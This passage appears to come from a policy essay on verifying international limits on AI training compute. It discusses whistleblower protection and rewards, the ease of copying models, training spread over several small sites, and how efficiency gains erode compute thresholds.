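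Legal protection for whistleblowers could bring such evidence out sooner. But SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an engineer who runs the chips and knows the true compute figure may not be covered. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, to people who report breaches of the act. Companies' own policies can differ between countries. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies, it told those with regional policies to describe the one covering most of their frontier AI staff, so their answers may not apply to staff in other regions.

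Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. If California paid at the same rates, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would earn an informant at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

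A secret should be harder to keep when more people share it, provided they decide independently whether to report it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is under 10 percent with 10 people and 63 percent with 100. Decisions on the Soviet fleets were not independent, because the same fear and the same bonuses kept whole crews quiet. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, in case an employer stops them from making contact. Whistleblower protection probably helps most in countries where whistleblowers can trust the courts, and much less where the state itself is hiding the training.

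### Copies, scattered sites and compute thresholds

Removing plutonium from a store shrinks the stock, but copying a trained model leaves the original file in place, so inspectors could not detect the copying by counting files. Verification therefore has to happen mostly during training, while the work still needs thousands of physical chips. Daley points out that a check that finds an illegal training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping models in a few well-guarded data centres, which would help only with models that inspectors know about.

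Developers may also be able to spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become almost as efficient as training in one place, and conclude that rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor groups of about 5,000 chips. This is the main reason to track chips, because dividing them among several sites doesn't change the total number.

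Compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and its developer could truthfully report a figure far below the EU's threshold. Models can also improve by spending more time reasoning about each question, with no new training run. Daley still thinks it makes sense to monitor training compute for now, because a large run is visible before the model is finished, but expects that states will have to keep changing what they monitor.

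Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, though they would have to monitor more developers each time. Or they could rely more on testing what models do, which is closer to what they want to know. But companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The whaling commission had an easier task in this respect, because the species in its catch reports were already well defined.
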